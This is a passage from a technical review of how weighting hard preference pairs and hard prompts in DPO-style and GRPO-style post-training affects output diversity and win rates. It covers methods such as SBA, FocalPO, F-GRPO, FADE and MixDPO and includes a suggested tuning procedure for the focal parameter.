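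Fixing γ avoids choosing a value because of one lucky score, but it leaves untested whether stronger down-weighting of hard pairs would help or hurt. In the batch of 100, γ = 0.05 lowers the hard pairs' share only from 65% to 60%, while γ = 0.2 lowers it to 42%. At γ = 0.2 the update reverses only for margins below about −5, so there was room to test a much larger change.

Kim and colleagues searched for λ on the dialogue task by training SBA at eight values between −0.5 and 3. The best, λ = 1.2, had a win rate of 57.0%, the same figure they report in their main comparison. They evaluated on 100 randomly chosen test prompts, and apparently used the same evaluation to choose λ and to compare the result with DPO. A win rate from 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the best of eight runs is likely to look better than it is. For summarisation and the larger models,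 they used λ = −0.5.

They also clipped R, the model's odds that the rejected response is better. Since R = e^(−m), where m is the margin, each limit on R corresponds to a limit on m. For SimPO, the table shows margins after subtracting the target margin.

| Experiment | λ | Range of R | Range of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | sweep | at least 0.01 | up to 4.6 |
| Summarisation, GPT-J | −0.5 | at least 0.025 | up to 3.7 |
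| Mistral-7B, DPO margin | −0.5 | at least 0.003 | up to 5.8 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO margin | −0.5 | 0.01 to 30 | −3.4 to 4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO margin | −0.5 | 0.01 to 100 | −4.6 to 4.6 |

Kim and colleagues introduced the lower limit because training sometimes produced large gradients when R became very small. This explanation fits positive values of λ. At λ = 1 and R = 0.01, for example, the weight is 25, fifty times its starting value. At λ = −0.5 and the same R, the weight is only 0.05, so large weights on easy pairs cannot explain the limit in the other four experiments. Their list of hyperparameters includes the limits but no search over them.

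With an ordinary clipping function, the loss is flat outside the allowed range of R, so a pair outside that range gets no gradient. The lower limit removes the easiest pairs from the update, and the upper limit removes the hardest. A Mistral-7B pair with a SimPO margin of −3.3 would get one of the largest weights in its batch, while a pair at −3.5 would get no weight. Capping the weight instead would keep both pairs in training and still stop either from dominating. For the Mistral-7B run with SimPO's margin, Kim and colleagues also mixed the SBA loss with the ordinary logistic loss, which also softens the weight on very hard pairs.

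Xu and colleagues report KLDPO results at τ = 0.1 and 0.05 for a model with one billion parameters, at 0.005 for one with three billion, and at 0.005 and 0.01 for one with eight billion. They trained the smallest model for two epochs, the point at which DPO did best, and matched training durations similarly for the larger models. The smallest model's temperatures don't overlap with those of the other two, so these results can't show whether larger models benefit from a stronger emphasis on hard pairs.

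Omni-DPO also needs a retuned learning rate, because the two factors that Peng and colleagues apply to the DPO loss can only shrink it. When the performance factor is 0.5, the loss falls to half for a pair with a large rating gap and to a quarter for a pair with equal ratings.

### A tuning procedure

The following procedure for focal loss combines these results and calculations, but it is not a published protocol. For KLDPO, a very high τ replaces γ = 0. No value of λ makes SBA exactly equivalent to DPO, so SBA needs a separate DPO baseline.

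1. Start from γ = 0. Choose β and the learning rate for plain DPO, using a set of prompts reserved for tuning, and keep that β for the main sweep. Repeat the best run with at least three random seeds to see how much each measure varies by chance.

2. Record the margins during the DPO run. From these, calculate the hard pairs' share and the effective sample size that each candidate γ would give. This takes no extra training, and it shows which values are too similar to be worth comparing. In the batch of 100, γ = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 give hard-pair shares of 73%, 80%, 90% and 98%. With margins near zero, all four would give almost the same share, and a sweep would mostly measure noise.

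3. Match the average weight. For each batch, divide the average of 1 − p by the average of w(m), and multiply the loss by the result, treating it as a constant in the gradient step. A running average over recent batches makes the correction less noisy. Both averages need only the margins, which the loss computes anyway.

4. Train at each γ with a few learning rates around DPO's best, using one seed. Then repeat the best learning rate for each γ with the other seeds. With four values of γ, three learning rates and three seeds, this takes 20 runs instead of 36.

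5. Log output entropy and held-out task scores beside the win rate. Sample at a fixed temperature on prompts outside the training set, and include pass@k for tasks with checkable answers. Record response length, which can affect both win rate and distinct-n. The log-probabilities of the chosen responses and of the model's likeliest tokens help to show where any lost probability went.

6. Move up through the values of γ and stop at the first one that loses diversity without a gain in win rate or task score. Count a change only if it exceeds the variation between seeds. Then go back to the previous value, or to γ = 0 if the first increase already fails.

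7. Compare the chosen setting with plain DPO at a higher β. The two have nearly the same optimum, so this run tests whether the focal factor adds anything that an existing setting can't provide. Do the final comparison on prompts that played no part in the tuning.

The stopping rule assumes that diversity falls steadily as γ rises. If it doesn't, the rule could miss a stronger setting that works better, so one run at the highest γ is a useful check before ending the sweep. If labels are noisy, it also helps to inspect a sample of the lowest-margin pairs before raising γ, since those pairs will receive most of the additional weight.

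## What happens to the diversity of outputs

### Entropy after pairwise training

Kim and colleagues compared the diversity of outputs under 13 pairwise losses. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, then trained the resulting model with each loss, keeping β, the learning rate and the batch size the same. The table shows results for the starting model and four of the losses. Both f-PO losses come from a family that an earlier team proposed. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the dataset's preferred responses.

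| Model | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.508 | 0.096 | 0.375 | 33.5% |
| DPO | 2.801 | 0.145 | 0.336 | 48.5% |
| SBA | 3.010 | 0.132 | 0.340 | 57.0% |
| f-PO, Jeffrey divergence | 2.436 | 0.166 | 0.271 | 51.5% |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon divergence | 2.531 | 0.154 | 0.283 | 54.5% |

DPO lowered the entropy by 0.71 nats. SBA lowered it by only 0.50 nats and had a higher win rate. SBA also did better than DPO on the two word-based measures. In the sweep over λ, the model trained at λ = −0.5 had a win rate and an entropy close to DPO's. Win rate and entropy both improved as λ increased, up to a point.

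The sweep neither confirms nor refutes the sharpening claim about hard pairs, because SBA gives more weight than DPO does to easy pairs as well as hard ones. It multiplies DPO's weights at margins of −m and m by the same factor. At λ = 1.2, the best value in the sweep, that factor is 3.2 at margins of ±1 and 23 at ±2. The extra diversity could come from the hard pairs, the easy pairs or the smaller share of the weight left for pairs with margins near zero.

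SBA raises entropy in some settings but not all. On a summarisation task with GPT-J and λ = −0.5, entropy rose from 0.276 under DPO to 0.318, and the win rate rose from 47% to 61%. These entropies are low because Kim and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.25. But when they combined SBA with a DPO variant that uses the forward KL divergence, entropy fell from 3.354 to 3.237, while the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.5%.

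### A focal loss among the baselines

The f-PO results bear more directly on hard pairs. In its pairwise version, f-PO applies a function f to the preference probability, so the loss on a pair is f(p). The standard function for the Jeffrey divergence is f(u) = (u − 1) log u, which gives

loss = −(1 − p) × log p

This is focal loss at γ = 1. If the implementation uses the standard function, the table therefore compares DPO with focal loss, and focal loss gave less diverse outputs on all three measures. The standard function for the Jensen-Shannon divergence also favours hard pairs over easy ones more than DPO does, and its weight at m = −2 is about 24 times its weight at m = 2. The model trained with the Jensen-Shannon divergence also gave less diverse outputs than DPO's on all three measures.

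These two results are the best pairwise support so far for the sharpening claim, but they have limits. Both losses change the balance mainly by giving easy pairs less weight, so that reduction, rather than the emphasis on hard pairs, could explain the results. The shared learning rate may also have suited these losses less well than it suited DPO. Lower entropy alone does not establish sharpening.

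The results also disagree with the earlier calculation for noisy labels. That calculation assumes many labels per pair and complete training, and this experiment probably had neither.

None of the teams mentioned so far has changed the weight of hard pairs alone and measured the entropy of the outputs. A suitable experiment would keep DPO's weight for pairs with a positive margin and multiply it by 1, 2 or 4 for pairs with a negative margin. It would match the average weight across the three multipliers, tune the learning rate separately for each and use several random seeds.

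The experiment would also need two datasets, one with off-policy pairs and one with responses sampled from the model itself. If squeezing is the cause, the multiplier should have a larger effect with the off-policy pairs. To establish sharpening, the experimenters would have to check that the trained model's samples had also become more likely under the reference model.

### Data that reinforce and data that smooth

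The choice of responses can also determine whether training narrows the outputs. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, describe an update by the distribution

q(y) ∝ π(y) / π₀(y)

where π is the new policy and π₀ the reference model. This differential information distribution puts most of its probability on the responses whose probability grew by the largest factor. Won and colleagues argue that when q has low entropy, the update reinforces the policy by concentrating its probability, and that when q has high entropy, the update smooths it.

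In one synthetic experiment, the chosen responses came from the reference model, π₀, and the rejected ones from another distribution, πᵣ. With β = 1, DPO's optimal policy is then proportional to π₀²/πᵣ. If πᵣ is flatter than the reference model, unlikely responses appear more often among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones, so the optimal policy is sharper than the reference model. If πᵣ is more peaked, the optimal policy is smoother.

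The four-response example starts with an entropy of 1.03 nats. If πᵣ is proportional to the square root of the reference probabilities, which makes it flatter, the optimal policy gives the top response a probability of 0.73 and has an entropy of 0.77 nats. If πᵣ is instead proportional to the reference probabilities raised to the power 1.5, the optimal policy gives the top response a probability of only 0.43 and has an entropy of 1.28 nats. The loss is the same in both cases. Focal loss has smaller optimal margins than DPO, so at its optimum it would weaken the sharpening in the first case and the smoothing in the second.

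Under both this account and the squeezing effect, rejecting unlikely responses tends to sharpen the model, while rejecting likely ones tends to smooth it. But Won and colleagues attribute the falling probability of chosen responses to smoothing. They report that real instruction-following datasets usually encode high-entropy differential information, which leads DPO to smooth the policy. Ren and Sutherland, by contrast, found that the most likely next tokens became more likely during DPO, at least in contexts taken from the chosen responses.

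The entropy of q does not reliably show whether the policy became sharper or smoother, because it also depends on how far the policy moved. Raising the four reference probabilities to the power 1.1 sharpens them slightly and gives q an entropy of 1.38. Raising them to the power 0.5 smooths them considerably but gives q a lower entropy, 1.29. Won and colleagues found that learning high-entropy differential information was associated with better general instruction-following, while low-entropy information helped on questions that require factual knowledge.

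### Weighting hard prompts in reinforcement learning

More experiments on difficulty weighting come from reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model samples several answers to a prompt, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the update makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. This setting has no preference margin, so difficulty is measured by the solve rate μ, the chance that a sampled answer is correct. Hard prompts have a low μ.

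GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method of this type, samples a group of N answers per prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability. If all N answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

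Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, explain how such training can lose rare solutions. Suppose a prompt has a solve rate of μ, and one rare type of correct solution has a probability of ρ. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers but misses the rare solution is

(1 − ρ)^N − (μ − ρ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability μ = 0.6, which includes a rare correct solution with probability ρ = 0.05. The chance that a group of N samples produces an update but doesn't include the rare solution is 44% for N = 2, 65% for N = 8 and 19% for N = 32. Small groups often produce no update because their answers are all correct or all incorrect, and large groups usually include the rare solution. A medium-sized group often reinforces the common solutions without including the rare one, which can then become less likely even as the total probability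 of a correct answer rises.

The team's remedy multiplies every advantage in a group of N answers by (1 − X/N)^γ, where X is the number of correct answers. This is the focal factor with the measured solve rate in place of the preference probability. At γ = 0.5 and N = 8, a group with one correct answer keeps 94% of its update and a group with seven keeps 35%. GRPO already weights each prompt in proportion to √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the solve rate, so the weight is highest at a solve rate of one half. With this γ, the factor moves the peak to one third, so the emphasis on hard prompts is mild.

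The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks from outside the training domain.

| Training | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@256 | Other tasks, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| GRPO, N = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, N = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, N = 8, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| F-GRPO, N = 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
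| GRPO, N = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |

With eight answers per prompt (N = 8), focal weighting raised pass@256 in mathematics by 6.2 points, to almost exactly the untrained model's level. It therefore prevented a loss of coverage but did not expand coverage beyond that model's. It matched GRPO run with four times as many answers per prompt, and pass@1 also rose. Another method, differential smoothing, reached a pass@256 of 73.8, but its pass@1 of 37.7 was lower than focal weighting's.

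The focal factor can only shrink updates, so it should be compared with a lower learning rate. Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate to match the average reduction. In mathematics, this change alone recovered 5.1 points of the 6.2-point gain, so most of that gain may come from smaller steps. On the other tasks, it recovered only 2.0 of 7.4 points, which is better evidence that the weighting itself helps.

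Plyusov and colleagues tested three models, each with GRPO and two related methods, DAPO and CISPO. Pass@256 in mathematics rose in all nine combinations, by 3.9 points on average, though one gain was only 0.3. They selected γ = 0.5 in seven of the nine cases and γ = 1 in the other two. They warn that larger values of γ may raise pass@256 but lower pass@1.

The team also compared solutions to measure variety among correct answers. With focal weighting, different solutions to the same problem were further apart in an embedding space on all six mathematics benchmarks. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, rated their strategies as more varied on all four benchmarks it assessed.

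Pass@k can fall even when each problem has only one correct solution. In a maze experiment where only the shortest route counted as correct, GRPO reduced pass@k because the model stopped finding that route in some mazes. Depending on group size, final pass@256 was 67% to 77% with GRPO and 76% to 97% with focal weighting at γ = 0.5.

### Why a hard prompt differs from a hard pair

The same focal factor can increase or reduce diversity, depending on which responses the update raises and lowers. On a hard prompt, the model samples its own answers, so most of the wrong answers penalised are ones it gives often. The rare correct answer gains probability mainly from these common wrong ones. In a hard pair, however, the rejected response may come from a person or another model. If the trained model already assigns that response a low probability, lowering it further causes squeezing.

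The table shows how each type of update changes the four-response example. For the prompts, it uses the average GRPO update without dividing by the standard deviation, which changes each logit by 4 × the response's probability × (its reward − μ), where 4 is the step size. For the hard pair, it includes only the push on the rejected response, with DPO's weight at m = −2. The step sizes are arbitrary, so only the direction of the change in entropy is comparable.

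| Update | Resulting probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.03 |
| Easy prompt: the 0.60 response is correct | 0.86, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Hard prompt: the 0.05 response is correct | 0.57, 0.26, 0.11, 0.07 | 1.08 |
| Hard pair: the 0.05 response is rejected | 0.70, 0.21, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.84 |

Moving weight from easy prompts to hard ones therefore reduces the updates that sharpen the model and increases those that flatten it. If training on a hard prompt continues, the correct answer eventually dominates and entropy falls again. The probability has then moved to a response that was unlikely at the start, so this fall in entropy is still not sharpening.

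A hard pair may also have the wrong label, and extra weight then reinforces the error. This is less likely when a program checks the answers to a hard prompt, because the program makes fewer such mistakes.

### Training for several attempts

Some methods train for pass@k directly instead of average reward. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show that this is equivalent to adjusting β for each prompt. They maximise pass@k minus β times the divergence from the reference model. The optimal policy is the same as for ordinary reward training with β replaced by

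β′ = β / ( k × (1 − μ*)^(k−1) )

where μ* is the optimal policy's own solve rate on the prompt. At β = 0.1 and k = 2, a prompt that the reference model solves 90% of the time has a β′ of 1.14 and an optimal solve rate of 96%. For a prompt that it solves 10% of the time, β′ is 0.27 and the optimal solve rate is 82%. With k = 1, the optimum is above 99.9% for both.

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor. This keeps their proportions the same as in the reference model, so training less strongly on easy prompts only leaves more probability on wrong answers. Any benefit to diversity must come from other prompts, through the parameters all prompts share.

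To test this in pairwise training, Matrenok and colleagues put β′ into the DPO loss to make @k-DPO. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and tested them on AIME 2026, a harder competition. Ordinary DPO helped mostly when the models had few attempts at each problem. For both models, @k-DPO with k = 2 overtook ordinary DPO as the number of attempts increased.

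This evidence concerns hard prompts within a pairwise loss, and the gradient works differently from a focal factor. DPO's gradient is proportional to β, so at the first step the easy prompt in the example gets about four times the gradient of the hard one. Its margin also grows faster, so its weight fades sooner. An easy pair reaches a margin of 2 after a log-ratio change of 1.8 nats, and a hard pair after 7.4 nats.

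Both values of β′ in the example are also well above 0.1. A comparison with ordinary DPO at a higher β would show whether varying β′ between prompts matters or whether stronger regularisation for every prompt would be enough.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they adapted GRPO and A\*PO, which trains on a single new answer per prompt. Training with k above 1 usually produced a smaller gain in pass@1 but better results at large numbers of attempts. The adapted A\*PO performed about as well as a dedicated pass@k method that needs at least k new answers per prompt.

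### Where a strong emphasis on hard prompts fails

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) varied the emphasis on hard prompts without changing the balance between rewarding successes and penalising failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and a 32-billion-parameter code model on 25,000 competitive programming problems. They weighted each prompt in proportion to μ(1 − μ)^α, where μ is the model's solve rate on that prompt. The weight peaks at a solve rate of 1/(1 + α), and setting α = 1 gives GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

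Both pass@1 and pass@100 were highest when the weight peaked at a solve rate between 0.3 and 0.5. For the 7B model, α = 2 improved pass@k by 5% over GRPO. This setting puts the peak weight at a solve rate of one third, as does F-GRPO with γ = 0.5. The larger model did best with α = 1.

A stronger emphasis fails partly because hard prompts give noisy gradients. If only one or two answers in a group are correct, chance largely determines which ones they are. A strong emphasis also leaves fewer prompts with any influence, especially late in training. In a batch with 90 prompts at a solve rate of 0.8 and 10 at 0.2, the effective sample size is 100 at α = 1, 68 at α = 2 and only 24 at α = 3. Decugis and colleagues observe that methods focused on the hardest problems can miss steady progress on medium ones while unsolvable ones provide no signal.

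Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforce-Ada* that no weight helps if every sampled answer is wrong. At a solve rate of 0.1, a group of eight contains no correct answer 43% of the time. All the advantages are then zero, so a larger weight changes nothing. They instead sample more answers to hard prompts. They derive this from maximising the average logarithm of the solve rate μ, whose gradient gives each prompt a weight of 1/μ. Drawing a number of answers proportional to 1/μ gives hard prompts the same emphasis and makes the group more likely to include a correct answer.

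Decugis and colleagues' method, FADE, adjusts the emphasis during training. α starts as high as 3 when the solve rate is low and falls to 1 as the solve rate rises. When entropy drops below a target, FADE also increases the penalty on failures. On a programming benchmark, FADE had the best pass@k results at every value of k. Removing the schedule for α reduced diversity.

The balance between successes and failures affects entropy separately from difficulty. In the reported runs, entropy fell faster when the updates gave more weight to successes than to failures. The paper explains this with a first-order formula, but the relevant term, as printed, would raise entropy when successes dominate. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the formula.

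Penalising failures more heavily kept entropy high but eventually reduced pass@100, because the weight changes collapsed towards a single direction. Entropy did not correlate with pass@100 across the methods tested. Higher entropy, like SBA's in the dialogue experiment, may therefore not mean that a model can solve more problems over many attempts.

### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that the squeezing effect also limits reinforcement learning. In GRPO, penalising unlikely wrong answers would cause the effect. They infer it from pass@128 on five sets of 30 competition problems.

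GRPO lowered average pass@128 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math from 40% to between 36% and 37%, depending on the amount of training data. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the average from 35% to between 47% and 51%. Huo and colleagues suggest that squeezing is worse in the smaller model because it starts with a more peaked distribution.

The fall in the smaller model is four to six problems out of 150, and its score improved on one of the five benchmarks. Its average pass@1 barely changed, from 3.0% to 3.1% in the run with the least data. Sharpening towards correct answers would have raised pass@1. Squeezing towards wrong answers could explain this pattern, but so could sampling noise.

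Their remedy, SPS, alternates GRPO with short phases in which the model trains to imitate a sample of its own answers, preferably unlikely ones. This reverses the push on those answers. Average pass@128 for the smaller model rose to between 42% and 45%, above both GRPO and the starting model. For the 7B model, SPS scored higher than GRPO with two of the three amounts of data and lower with the third. The imitation phases used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a thousandth of GRPO's rate, so it is uncertain how much they changed the model directly.

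Plyusov and colleagues measured lost probability more directly by tracking a fixed set of correct solutions to which Qwen2.5-7B gave low probability before training. Under GRPO, the negative log-likelihood of these solutions rose by 0.19 with N = 2, 0.68 with N = 8 and 0.52 with N = 32. The solutions therefore lost the most probability at N = 8, the group size with the lowest pass@256. With focal weighting at N = 8, the rise was 0.46. These results are consistent with both squeezing and the chance of missing rare solutions, because the measurement doesn't show which responses gained the lost probability.

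## What happens to downstream performance

Researchers judge a preference-trained model mainly by its win rate on open-ended prompts and its scores on benchmarks with fixed answers. Several teams have found that win rates rise when they give hard pairs less weight or remove them from the data. In the same experiments, math scores mostly stayed level or fell. The teams define "hard" differently, so only some of their results apply directly to the weight curve.

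### FocalPO's comparison with DPO and focal loss

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test. Focal loss at γ = 1 did worse than DPO, while FocalPO at γ = 0.05, which gives hard pairs slightly less weight than DPO does, did better.

The main experiments compare FocalPO with DPO on two models. Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, which contains responses from several other language models, judged by GPT-4. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs of its own responses, scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. The table gives win rates in per cent. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts and compares the answers with those of an older version of GPT-4.

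| Model and loss | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 47.5 | 48.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FocalPO | 49.8 | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 18.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B, FocalPO | 20.1 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

Five of the six gains are 2.3 points or less. A raw win rate from 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 to 1.8 points, so most of these gains could be due to chance. On Mistral, FocalPO's relative weights were also nearly the same as DPO's, because β was only 0.01. The sixth gain, in length-controlled win rate on Llama-3, is 6.5 points. FocalPO's length-controlled score there is 4.9 points above its raw score, while DPO's is 0.7 above, which suggests that FocalPO's answers were shorter than DPO's.

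Focal loss could have performed poorly because its exponent was much larger or because it used the same learning rate as FocalPO. Liu and colleagues didn't measure diversity, so their experiment can't show whether sharpening contributed to this.

FocalPO produced a larger gain on Llama-3, which trained on its own responses, than on Mistral, which trained on off-policy pairs. This is weak evidence that FocalPO doesn't help by reducing the squeezing effect, because in that case one would expect the larger gain on Mistral. But the models differ in other ways, and Liu and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for Llama-3.

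### Rankings that DPO leaves uncorrected

Liu and colleagues were motivated by Chen and colleagues' 2024 finding that DPO flipped fewer than 10% of the pairs a model had misranked by raw likelihood. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on Anthropic-HH, with three random seeds each, and followed 1,000 training pairs. The loss kept falling and the margin kept growing even on misranked pairs that never flipped, so DPO was learning from these pairs, but not enough to reverse their order.

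As pair A showed, a pair flips only after its margin makes up for the reference model's preference. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 50 nats and β is 0.1, the pair's loss has to fall below 0.007, about a hundredth of its starting value. With a smaller β, the loss doesn't have to fall as far, but the log-ratio between the responses still has to change by 50 nats.

Giving hard pairs more weight might flip the model's ranking of more of them, but this would not necessarily improve its answers. Chen and colleagues measured Pythia-2.8B's win rate on 500 training prompts during DPO training. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. Once the model's parameters had moved far from their starting values, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy was still rising and test loss was still falling.

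Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a constant between 0 and 2. The two measures agreed more closely when the reference model had more influence. A loss that pushes hard enough to flip distant pairs may therefore move the model into the range where its answers get worse. This is a reason to be cautious about strong weighting, but it is an inference, because they did not vary the weight on hard pairs.

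In the same study, the individual pairs that were hardest to learn were much longer than the easy ones and had more ambiguous labels. A pair can therefore be difficult in several ways at once, which makes it harder to explain why hard pairs hurt performance.

### Training without the hard pairs

Gao and colleagues removed the pairs with the highest validation loss. They tested Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k, a smaller, more carefully labeled dataset. They trained each model with DPO for one epoch in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to difficult, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order.

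Training on the easier pairs gave better results for every combination of model and dataset. In the sorted runs, the win rate dropped once training reached the difficult pairs. Across the four models on UltraFeedback, training on those pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Sorted and shuffled easy pairs gave similar results, so the order itself mattered little. Gao and colleagues tuned each learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it in the other runs, so tuning can't explain why the easier pairs worked better. The win rates were measured with ArmoRM.

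Pang and colleagues found the same trend when they instead defined difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings. They divided UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each subset with DPO. Both the raw and length-controlled win rates were highest after training on pairs with large rating gaps and lowest after training on pairs with small ones. Training on the small-gap pairs also reduced the loss more slowly and produced smaller margins. Because each model was trained on only one level of difficulty, the experiment compares the effects of training on each level but doesn't show how a loss should divide its weight among them.

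Gao and colleagues turned their finding into a method, Selective DPO, which trains on the easiest half of the data in order of increasing difficulty. Pang and colleagues later ran it as a baseline, using the released difficulty scores but a newer judge, GPT-4.1. The table shows both teams' AlpacaEval 2 win rates, with the length-controlled figure first and the raw figure second.

| Team and model | DPO | Selective DPO |
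|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 15.1 / 12.5 | 27.1 / 28.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 18.2 / 15.5 | 24.9 / 25.3 |
| Pang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 5.1 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 5.5 |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 9.4 / 16.8 | 8.9 / 30.4 |

In the later test, Selective DPO had no advantage over DPO on either model once answer length was controlled for. On Llama-3-8B its raw win rate was much higher than DPO's, so the gain probably came largely from longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour length. The two teams' results may also differ because of the judge or details of training. Either way, the benefit of removing hard pairs is less certain than the original scores suggest.

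In the original study, the Selective DPO model's responses to test prompts had negative log-likelihoods closer to zero than the DPO model's responses. This suggests lower entropy, so removing the hard pairs seems to have narrowed the outputs, which is the opposite of what the sharpening claim predicts. The evidence is only suggestive, because Selective DPO also trained on half as many pairs and in a fixed order.

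### Imitation instead of preference learning

Pang and colleagues argue that close pairs are useful if the model trains on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the easier pairs in order of difficulty, then applies supervised fine-tuning to the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with the smallest rating gaps. The second stage doesn't push down any rejected response, so it avoids the usual cause of squeezing.

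On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for DPO, and a raw win rate of 36.7%, compared with 16.8%. It did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, scoring 16.6% to DPO's 20.4%. On Mistral-7B, it beat DPO by 2.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and roughly matched it on Arena-Hard.

It isn't clear that the gain comes from information in the close pairs. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, without any preference loss, its raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 1.7%. Sending more pairs to the supervised stage of MixDPO also hurt:

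| Rating gap below which pairs go to supervised training | Approximate share of the data | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| 1.0 | 25% | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 3.8 | 2.6 |

A brief imitation stage might help regardless of which pairs it uses, for example by changing the length or style of the answers. A test of robustness to rating errors gives some evidence against this. Pang and colleagues moved the hardest tenth of the pairs into DPO and used the next-hardest tenth for the supervised stage instead. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7%, slightly below that of DPO alone. So an imitation stage of the same size gave no length-controlled gain when the hardest pairs stayed in DPO.

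MixDPO was also compared with three methods that try to stop chosen responses from becoming less likely, and all three had lower length-controlled win rates than plain DPO. Adding a supervised term to DPO for every pair gave 4.3%, and two other modified losses gave 4.5% and 4.6%. If these methods did prevent the drop in probability and had suitable settings, that drop can't have been the main limit on win rate in this setup.

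### Gains from emphasising hard examples

Omni-DPO provides the main evidence that giving more weight to pairs the model has not yet learned can help. Peng and colleagues report that it outperformed the baseline methods on every mathematics benchmark they used, and that Gemma-2-9B-it trained with Omni-DPO beat Claude 3 Opus by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard. The comparison with Claude is weak evidence about the weighting because the two models differ in almost every way. The mathematics results are more relevant, but Omni-DPO also changes the loss in other ways.

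One of those changes, the quality weight, could protect the model from bad labels. Peng and colleagues compared rating gaps with the model's margins and found that the two often don't match. Some pairs have a clear winner that the model hasn't learned to prefer, and Omni-DPO gives these pairs the most weight. Removing pairs by validation loss would discard many of these pairs along with the ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

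How well the quality weight works depends on where the ratings come from. For example, if three pairs have rating gaps of 4, 0.5 and −2 and the constant η is 1, their quality weights are 0.98, 0.62 and 0.12. The negative gap means that the rater prefers the response labelled as rejected, and that pair has about an eighth of the influence of the first. But if the same ratings were also used to decide which response to label as chosen, no gap can be negative. The weight then reduces the influence of pairs with similar ratings, but not of pairs where the rater is confidently wrong. Peng and colleagues found that stronger raters generally gave better results, which is consistent with the emphasis needing reliable labels.

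A fair test of Omni-DPO's weighting would change only the exponent of the performance factor and keep the quality weight, per-token likelihoods and supervised term the same.

*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) emphasises hard rejected responses instead of hard pairs. In its data, each prompt has one preferred response and several rejected ones. A rejected response counts as hard if its estimated reward is high, which makes it close in quality to the preferred one. The loss weights each rejected response in proportion to e^(γ × reward). For example, with γ = 2 and invented rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the three responses get 88%, 12% and 0.2% of the weight. To save computation, training uses one sampled rejected response per step.

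On Anthropic-HH, the trained models had reward scores similar to those of DPO and other methods, and similar BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference answers. Their average reward margin, however, was 89% larger, and on a separate safety dataset it was 83% larger. Zou and colleagues interpret a larger margin as a sign of fewer harmful responses. But the margin compares responses already in the dataset, and a model can widen it without writing better answers. The similar BLEU and reward scores suggest that the quality of the generated text hardly changed.

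Zou and colleagues also prove that their loss needs less data than one that learns the full ranking of the responses. With n responses per prompt, the bound on its error is smaller by a factor of n. That advantage may come from learning only which response is best, so it isn't evidence that emphasizing hard responses helps.

Zou and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both measure difficulty by closeness in quality, and their seemingly conflicting results may be compatible. Pang and colleagues measured win rates after training on close pairs alone, while Zou and colleagues measured margins after training that compared the best response with several others. Training on close comparisons could widen the margins without raising the win rate. Responses nearly as good as the preferred one are also likely to have a fairly high probability under the model, so pushing them down would probably cause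 less squeezing.

### Mathematics scores

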